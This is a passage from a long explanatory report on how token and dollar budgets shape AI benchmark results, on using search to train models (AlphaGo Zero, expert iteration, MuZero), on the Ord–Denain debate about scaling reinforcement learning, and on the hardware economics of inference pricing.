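| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

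McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to rise beyond typical budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's small gain came from a small increase in budget. Relative to its size, that increase raised scores nearly as much as the increase on FrontierMath did, although the estimate is rough because it covers such a narrow range of budgets. HealthBench scores barely changed when the budget increased 600-fold. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the language model that graded their answers may have been unable to recognise further improvement.

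The gains behind these averages also varied widely between models, especially on FrontierMath, where the standard deviation was 11 points. Only 12 problems came from FrontierMath, so each one is worth more than 8 points in a single attempt.

To see whether a curve had levelled off, the team measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2).

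A model's score counted as having plateaued if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models in a separate set of AISI data were also still improving on capture-the-flag tasks, which had a limit of 50 million tokens. In these tasks, an agent has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

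The seventh benchmark is The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps and a limit of 100 million tokens. In earlier AISI work on such exercises, Folkerts and colleagues found that agents got further with more tokens. Of the five models with results in the newer paper, the oldest and the most recent both reached a plateau. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at a low score, and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, did so after completing most of the steps.

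A plateau can also mean that an agent has stopped trying anything new. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsuccessful attempts ended with tokens left because the agent kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback used up the whole budget. The agents might have searched for longer if they had been run differently, so a flat curve from this experiment doesn't prove that more compute wouldn't help.

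Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the agent answer a question more than once raised its score by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right, but by 9 points when it didn't. Outside a benchmark, users often can't tell the agent whether an answer is right.

Even the 9 points depend on lenient scoring, which gave an attempt full credit if any answer in it was right. When the team counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse.

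### What newer models do with a larger budget

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them. They applied this split to every benchmark except The Last Ones, which is a single task.

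Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks, and on most of them the gain came mainly on harder tasks. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Since newer models solve harder problems, which tend to need more tokens, this comparison could hide a gain in efficiency. But the overall pattern was the same on tasks that every model could solve.

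When a new model is more efficient than its predecessor, its scores improve even on a small budget, because it finishes tasks that the older model could not finish within the limit. A small budget may not show that the new model can solve harder tasks, because these take a lot of tokens even for a model that can do them. A low limit can therefore hide much of the difference between two generations of models.

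How a tester divides the budget also affects the score. The team compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a success if any of the ten was right. At the full budget, using ten short attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. The short attempts were ahead at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but needed at least 9 million to pull ahead on FrontierMath, because with smaller budgets each attempt ended before the agent had made real progress.

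Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. The three most recent on FrontierMath did slightly worse with ten short attempts, even though the scoring assumed that someone could pick out the correct answer. The coding agents in *When Agents Slow Down*, by contrast, did better with several fresh sessions once the budget was large. The best way to divide the budget probably depends on the task and on how well the model keeps track of its own work.

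### Long tasks run out of budget first

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This is compatible with the small gains in the table because it is measured from a budget of 1 million tokens instead of the highest budgets that other testers had used.

According to the post, a fixed limit also affects some tasks more than others because tasks that take people longer need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. For each task, it found the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person needs for the task, following a power law with a fitted exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore requires roughly 5 to 10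 times as many tokens.

AISI illustrates this with round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures are only a loose guide, because they rise faster than the fitted exponents imply and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved.

Agents with a fixed token limit run out on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. About 8% of the capture-the-flag tasks required at least 10 million tokens.

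This has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated success rate. AISI uses a rate of 80% for its cyber tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. Older models gained less from the same increase. (The models in this comparison include GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to the technology site The Decoder.)

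The budget affects the measured speed of progress as well as the scores themselves. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### What $300 buys on an open problem

Epoch AI set its limit in dollars when it tested models on unsolved mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so software can check the result even though nobody knows the answer in advance.

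Five models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was not yet public, solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A pricing problem showed how much Astra's score depended on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated costs at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. On the same run, Astra would have scored zero with a $200 limit and had three solutions instead of two with a $500 limit.

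That calculation assumes that Astra would have worked the same way under each limit. The agent had a tool that displayed its remaining budget, and when it had spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 left. If the tool had shown almost nothing left, the agent might have written up its best idea instead of starting on a new one. The same uncertainty applies whenever researchers run an agent for a long time and then ask what it had achieved by an earlier point.

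Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved. The equivalent figure for the benchmark run would be roughly $10,000 if every attempt had cost the planned $300. Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 of the remaining conjectures, produced no solutions. But Epoch AI had not designed these attempts to measure the effect of budget, and some of the money was spent on solving the same conjectures again.

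The repeated solutions do give a rough curve of score against budget for a single problem. Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. With a limit of $100 per attempt, two of the six would have succeeded, with $200 four, and with $300 all six. A tester who made one attempt with a $100 limit would probably have concluded that Astra could not solve the problem.

OpenAI has plotted success against inference compute for another Erdős problem, the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with many more such pairs. After verifying the proof, the company measured how often its models solved the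 problem with different amounts of inference compute. These success rates are more informative than a single success, which could be luck, because they can show whether a larger budget makes the models solve the problem reliably. They are still weak evidence about other open problems, since OpenAI chose this one after a model had solved it.

In Epoch AI's benchmark, the $300 also has to cover writing the proof in Lean, which can be much harder than writing it for a mathematician. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still score zero. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from an established theorem that the Lean library lacked.

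Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, records that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions from some source by 29 October 2026, within two months of the low scores. Many of these solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The low scores were therefore not a limit on AI in general, though the solutions don't show what Astra would have achieved with more money.

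### Reporting cost with accuracy

Raising every limit would create a different problem, because a developer could climb a leaderboard just by spending more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that this was already happening with coding agents. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, to test three published agents that examined their failed programs in elaborate ways before trying again. For comparison, they ran an ordinary model up to five times on each problem, making the output slightly more random with each attempt and stopping when a program passed the example tests.

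The simple method was about as accurate as the best agent. The agents Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced these agents presented cost as a main result. Without a comparison at equal cost, nobody could tell whether an agent was more accurate because of its design or just because it made more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the elaborate methods might still help on harder programming tasks.

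One recommended method is to plot accuracy against cost and look for the systems that offer the best combinations. Suppose a cheap system solves 70% of tasks at $1 each and an expensive one solves 90% at $9. An operator who sends half the tasks to each will solve 80% at an average of $5. A third system that solves 78% for $6 is therefore not worth using, even though it is more accurate than the cheap system and costs less than the expensive one.

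The right measure of cost depends on what it is used for. Researchers testing whether a new design works may prefer to hold compute constant, because prices change and large companies get discounts. Buyers need the price in dollars, and technical measures such as the number of parameters used per token can be a poor guide to it. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models use a similar number of parameters per token.

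For a safety test, the relevant budget is that of the person who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues argue for measuring performance at low budgets, to show what almost anyone could do, and at high budgets, to show what a well-funded group could do. In his 2026 ICML conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposed including curves of performance against budget in preparedness frameworks, the policies AI companies use to decide which safeguards a model needs.

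Testing models at high budgets is expensive, particularly on tasks that take hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest that gives an informative result, by checking whether extra compute still lets models solve more tasks. It is also developing ways to predict high-budget scores from tests at lower budgets. Such predictions will be hardest for the tasks that matter most here, which are those that models solve only at high budgets, because a task that a model needs 30 million tokens to solve looks the same at 3 million as one it can't solve at all.

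## Using inference compute to train better models

A developer can also run a model at length before anyone uses it, then train it on the results. A slow procedure, such as tree search or checking many attempts, finds better answers than the model gives immediately. Training then teaches the model to give those answers directly, and the developer repeats the slow procedure with the improved model. Researchers call the slow procedure amplification and the training distillation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that "search improves training targets, and training improves future search." Although the slow procedure only runs the model, its compute counts as training compute because the developer pays for it once, while producing the model.

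### The loss function of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero generated its training data by playing against itself with 1,600 simulations per move. For each position, it stored the search's move probabilities π, which come from the visit counts, and the game's result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The network produces its own move probabilities p and a value v. Training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the loss

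l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second sums over all moves a and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The last term discourages large parameters, and the constant c sets how strongly.

In the earlier example with three legal moves, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after seven visits the counts were four, three and zero. The targets are therefore 0.57, 0.43 and 0. With natural logarithms, the second term starts at 0.81, and training can reduce it to 0.68, mostly by raising B's probability. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the value up.

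The target for C is zero only because the search never tried it. Even if C were a good move, the network would learn to give it a low prior, and later searches would be even less likely to try it. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds random noise to the priors at the root during self-play, so that the search can try any move.

The move targets are only as good as the search, which relies on the network's own evaluations. The rules of Go determine each game's result, z, so training on the results keeps correcting those evaluations. AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games of self-play, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same network design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. Imitating a fixed set of human games limits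 what a network can learn, while AlphaGo Zero's search kept producing better moves to imitate.

### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and named it expert iteration. In each round, a neural network, the apprentice, generates positions by playing against itself. A tree search, the expert, then searches from those positions, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices. The new apprentice guides the search in the next round. Progress depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, and on how much training can narrow that gap.

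The experiments used 9×9 Hex. The first expert was a fairly crude Monte Carlo tree search with no network, which ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each one with random play. After training on 400,000 of the expert's moves, the network played as well as the expert with one forward pass per move and no search, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of games against the original with the same number of simulations, although each simulation took about twice as long. With twice as many simulations, the original search would have won only 56%. Training on the search's output therefore improved the next search far more than doubling the running time would have.

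The apprentice's training target also matters. One network learned to predict only the move that the expert chose, and another learned to predict the share of visits that each move received. They predicted the expert's choice almost equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equally good, their visit shares are similar, so training penalizes confusing them only slightly and can concentrate on decisions that matter more.

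Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE for the same number of network evaluations. REINFORCE is an RL method that uses no search and adjusts a policy according to whether it won or lost. The final program played against MoHex 1.0, then the newest available version of a champion Hex program. It won 75.3% of games when both used the same number of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. Its training curves were still rising when the experiment ended, so the results don't show where improvement would have leveled off.

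### Planning while learning and while acting

If the network learns what the search finds, the finished system may no longer need to search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by switching off parts of MuZero's search on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, box-pushing puzzles and 9×9 Go. They scored performance on a scale where an untrained policy is 0% and full MuZero is 100%.

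| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Producing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the gain came from search during training, which improved the targets and led the agent into better situations to learn from. Search after training added about ten points at the median, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. This fits AlphaGo Zero's results on the full Go board, where search still added over 2,000 Elo points after 40 days of training.

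Shallow searches could produce good training data. Even in Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned model with the exact simulator to test whether the model's errors explained why the program gained so little from search after training. Larger searches still improved the median score by only about two points. In another test, the program searched all moves evenly instead of favouring those its policy preferred, and performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. The likely reason is that MuZero had learned accurate values for the situations its policy usually reached, but poor ones for situations that followed unlikely moves.

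It is unclear why search after training added so little in a puzzle like Sokoban. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that popular test environments may require less reasoning than they appear to. Each agent also learned a single task, usually one with predictable consequences and little hidden information. In a maze game with unfamiliar mazes, search with the exact simulator helped a little, but the score levelled off far below what training on those mazes would have achieved. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much planning would help a general system on unfamiliar problems.

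### A chess network that plays without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of what a network can learn. They took the positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

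| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |

The transformer could not have reached this level by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches new ones. On the website Lichess it earned a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. People often resign lost games, while programs play on, and the transformer sometimes failed to finish a game it was winning. In those positions it rated many moves as equally good, and it kept no record of a plan from one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had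 Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the player did rely on some search.

The transformer played without search but used roughly as much compute per move as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations. It replaced a sequence of small evaluations with a few large ones. Each of its evaluations processes 79 tokens, and a position has about 30 legal moves, so by the 2N rule one move takes about 1.3 trillion FLOP. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. If it applies nearly all of them at each of the 64 squares, 400 simulations take about 1.4 trillion FLOP.

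The transformer was still 412 Elo points weaker than its teacher, a gap at which it would be expected to score about one point in twelve games. Increasing the model from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling it again added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether closing the gap would take a larger model or a different design.

Other work suggests that design and training methods account for some of it. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that a different loss function brought the 270-million-parameter network level with AlphaZero using 400 simulations on puzzles. The results in the table already include that change, and the network is still 171 points behind AlphaZero in games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the team behind Leela Chess Zero, describes a transformer built for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues say it beats theirs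 at a similar size with less compute. The best programs still search, though. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 in April 2026, on a different rating scale from the table's.

The chess experiment also covers only one round of the loop. Stockfish didn't use the transformer in its own search, so Stockfish never improved, and Ruoss and colleagues thought a student trained this way was unlikely to become much better than its teacher.

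### The loop in language models

For a language model, the slow procedure is usually a long chain of reasoning, repeated attempts, or both. In the simplest version, the developer collects problems with checkable answers, has the model try each one many times, and trains it on the attempts that pass. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one solution. If training raises the success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 97%. In later rounds, the model may solve problems that it failed to solve in the first.

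Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In a common method called GRPO, the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt in a group succeeds or every one fails, the model learns nothing from the comparison. When the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, all 16 attempts fail in about 98% of groups of 16, so developers need problems near the limit of the model's current ability.

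In distillation, a strong model writes out its reasoning and a smaller model learns to reproduce it. The smaller model needs less compute per token. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which replies to an argument by Ord, Denain names distillation as one reason prices fall. He also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

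AlphaGo Zero's search supplies a separate target for each move, but a language model graded only pass or fail receives at most one bit of information for an attempt that may run to 10,000 tokens. In next-token prediction, the ordinary way of training on text, every token comes with a correct answer. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction does.

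AlphaGo Zero also condenses its search into a single forward pass, whereas RL on chains of reasoning mostly teaches a model to make good use of a longer chain. Ord cites an early comparison in which the chains became about 30 times longer. Denain agrees that RL does not seem to fit many more steps of reasoning into each forward pass, so the gains still depend on longer answers. Training can partly reverse this growth in length. For example, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much shorter than its predecessor's.

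### What the attempts cost

By the 2N and 6N rules, if training uses a fraction f of the tokens that the model generates, generation accounts for

2N / (2N + 6N × f) = 1 / (1 + 3f)

of the compute. That is 25% if training uses every attempt once, 77% if it uses a tenth of them, and 87% if it uses a twentieth. The share of running time is usually larger, because training can process all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel. If an update needs a complete batch, one very long attempt can hold up the rest. An agent that runs programs or opens web pages adds waiting time of its own.

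The imbalance is far greater when each training example requires a search. In AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, self-play took roughly 1.2 trillion network evaluations, at about 150 moves per game. Training processed 1.4 billion positions, each requiring about as much compute as three evaluations, so self-play used about 270 times as much compute as training. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network, though the two generations differ in speed. Anthony and colleagues' program also spent most of its running time on the expert's moves. They noted that this work is easy to divide among many machines, because each search is independent and its result takes up less than a kilobyte.

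### How much more RL can buy

Reasoning models began with very little RL compute, so developers could multiply it many times at little expense. Ord argued in October 2025 that this period was nearly over. His evidence starts with OpenAI's two charts for o1, whose compute axes both appear to cover a factor of 100. Over that range, inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME exam from about 20% to 80%, and RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. If the RL line is half as steep, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

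The rounded scores give a somewhat smaller factor of about 4,300, based on gains of 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Small errors in reading the slopes change the factor a lot because the slopes are in the exponent.

Ord checked his estimate against a chart from the launch of o3, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. That slope is almost the same as his estimate, although o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways. He also noted that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. His rule predicts a factor of roughly three, the square root of ten, if each model had ten times the RL compute of the one before. Ord inferred GPT-5's tenfold increase from the pattern itself, so the comparison is a weak test of the rule.

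At this rate, whether more RL is worth the compute depends on how much compute RL already uses. In the table, pre-training (the main run on text) uses 1 unit of compute.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Each step down the table helps about as much as tripling the inference compute used on every answer. The first step provided that gain at a low cost. Ord thought that leading developers were close to the third row, and that xAI had suggested it had already reached that row with Grok 4.

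The next step could still save compute overall for a heavily used model. It takes 9 units of training compute and avoids increasing inference compute by about 2.2 times its present level, so it breaks even if lifetime inference at the present level would take a little over 4 units. The step after that breaks even at about 42 units.

Ord's most pessimistic estimate is for the jumps between generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of which used about 100 times more pre-training compute. He equated this with 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore with a million times more RL compute. At Jones's average rate from Hex, 100 times more training is worth only about 225 times more inference, so the RL increase falls to about 50,000 times. A developer whose RL already costs as much as pre-training could not afford either increase.

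In his reply, Denain accepts that the gains from RL come largely from longer outputs, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But he points out that RL also makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute would have allowed before. He mainly objects to the number, because OpenAI removed the figures from its axes, the charts have few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

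He also expects RL methods to have improved since o1 and o3, citing a study of RL scaling in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled while its inference slope stayed the same, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100 and the disadvantage would disappear. The study shows how sensitive Ord's estimate is to the training method, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so it doesn't provide a better estimate. Developers had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the cost, and Denain thinks much of their later effort went into new subjects instead of getting the most out of mathematics and code.

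The claim that RL was a less efficient use of extra compute than inference is reasonable for o1 and o3, but the factor of 10,000 is too uncertain to project to later models. Ord went further and suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That doesn't fit well with models released up to March 2026. McFadyen and colleagues found that each generation solved tasks its predecessors could not, and often used fewer tokens on the tasks it could do. However, their results don't separate the effects of RL from those of pre-training or better methods.

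### Training on answers that are hard to check

The loop improves a model only if the verifier can distinguish better answers from worse ones. A flawed verifier does more damage here than when it chooses a single answer for a user, because its mistakes become training data. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, about 5% of the accepted attempts are wrong. At a success rate of 5%, nearly half are wrong, and at 1%, five out of six are. The hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn, therefore produce the training data with the largest share of wrong answers. Training on these mistakes can then make them more common in the next round.

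Voting can sometimes replace a verifier. Training a model on its most common answer to each problem can make a single attempt as accurate as the vote, but it also reinforces errors when that answer is wrong. A reward model works for more kinds of task, but repeated training favours any answer it scores highly, including answers that exploit its flaws.

Experts can judge work that no program can check, but the loop needs very many judgements. One round with 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems produces 160,000 answers. Grading them at ten minutes each would take about 13 years of full-time work, and the next round would need new grades because the model would write different answers.

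## What inference costs, and how prices change

Every token takes up time on a chip, whether a developer is generating training data or a customer is asking a question. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (the text the model writes, including its reasoning) than for input (the text it reads). *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, reports list prices on 6 October 2026 of $0.06 to $10 per million input tokens and $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens. With the study's simplest set-up, a task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the $0.055 it cost with a GLM model.

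### Why output costs more than input

By the 2N rule, reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. The difference in price comes mainly from memory. A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before multiplying by it, and the fetch takes far longer than the multiplication. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens. The model writes its answer one token at a time, so the chip has to fetch all the parameters again for every token.

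Operators reduce this cost by serving many users together in a batch, so that each reading of the parameters produces one token for every user. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for short texts on a single chip. With b users in the batch, the time to produce the next token for all of them is the larger of

- p × N / B, the time to read the parameters, and
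- 2 × N × b / C, the time to do the arithmetic.

N is the number of parameters and p is the number of bytes per parameter. The chip can read B bytes and perform C FLOP per second. It reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the overall speed.

Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Suppose it runs on a chip that reads 3.3 trillion bytes and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP each second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100, and that the chip rents for $2 an hour.

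| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 206 | $2.69 |
| 10 | 4.8 ms | 206 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 4.8 ms | 206 | $0.027 |
| 303 | 4.8 ms | 206 | $0.009 |
| 1,000 | 16 ms | 63 | $0.009 |

Each additional user, up to about 300, costs the operator almost nothing because the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the speed, so a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing the cost. The best batch size is p × C / (2 × B), which depends on the chip and the bytes per parameter but not on the size of the model. An operator needs enough traffic to fill a batch of that size, and someone who rents a chip and is the model's only user pays the price in the top row.

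List prices reflect the difference in cost between reading and writing tokens. *RoTA-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, lists prices per million input and output tokens of $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5, and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Input can still make up most of an agent's bill, because the agent rereads its history at every step. On the benchmark's 100 tasks, Astra read 30 million tokens and wrote 1.2 million, so at list prices input accounted for $300 of the $359 total.

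### The cost of a long context

Attention needs information about every earlier token. The software keeps this information in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two lists of numbers it holds for each token) to avoid recomputing it at each step. The cache grows with every token, and in a standard design the chip has to read all of it to generate the next token. All users in a batch share the model's parameters, but each has a separate cache.

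With Llama 3 8B's layout, the store takes about 131,000 bytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, which a later version of the model can handle, takes 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model's 16 gigabytes of parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for the parameters and only four users with texts that long. Each step then reads 68 gigabytes, and a million tokens cost about $2.90 in chip time, over 300 times the lowest figure in the table. The last tokens in a long chain of reasoning can therefore cost much more to produce than the first.

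Operators avoid most of this increase by spreading the store over several chips, compressing it, or using models that attend to only part of the text. Customers pay a much smaller increase for long requests. According to *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's input rate doubles and its output rate rises by half for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Providers also give discounts when an agent resends the same history, since they can reuse the store instead of processing the text again.

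### Why extra chips can't hurry a single chain

An operator can split a model across several chips, each of which reads only its share of the parameters. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the exchanges take longer as more chips take part. In Erdil's model, with the best batch size, a group of G chips takes

layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√G − 1) + p × N / (G × B)

to produce a token. The first term is the time for four exchanges per layer, and it grows with G. The second is the time to read the parameters, which shrinks. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, the same chip figures give the following results.

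| Chips | Reading | Exchanges | Tokens per second for each user | Chip time per token, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | 15 |

Going from 2 chips to 8 more than triples speed and uses about 20% more chip time per token. Going from 8 to 26 raises speed by another half and more than doubles the chip time per token. Adding more chips beyond that makes each token slower. The last row is too pessimistic, because a large group could use a connection layout with shorter delays, but exchanges between chips would still limit speed. Erdil shows that when the fastest setting uses many chips, it generally costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting.

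These estimates were reasonably close to market speeds and prices in 2024. The fastest provider Erdil cites offered Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for $0.90 per million tokens, and Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for $0.20 per million. He found that both speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum his model predicted, and the prices were less than double the cost of renting the chips.

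At 235 tokens per second, a 100,000-token chain of reasoning takes about seven minutes. An operator with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand chains in those seven minutes, but couldn't finish any of them sooner. Someone who needs an answer within a minute can use about 14,000 tokens of reasoning per chain. Extra compute has to go into parallel attempts, which help only if the system can choose well among them. Tree search is partly parallel, since the branches in one round can run together but the next round has to wait for their scores.

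A chip can process sixteen parallel attempts at one question as a batch, so that they share each reading of the parameters. If the chip has spare capacity, the batch takes little longer than a single attempt. A customer who pays by the token still pays for the output of all sixteen.

The two main ways to speed up a single chain are speculative decoding and different hardware. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it does when reading a prompt. The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the draft. On the hardware side, the technology publisher O'Reilly reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a mode that generates about 750 tokens per second, roughly 14 times the normal pace, on chips from Cerebras. Each chip is about the size of a silicon wafer and holds its memory next to its processors. At that rate,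 a 100,000-token chain takes a little over two minutes instead of half an hour.

### The price of a given score

Buyers care less about the price of a token than about the price of a result, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. People often confuse two measures of this price. The fixed-capability price tracks the cost of reaching a given level of performance over time. The frontier cost is the cost of the best performance available at each date.

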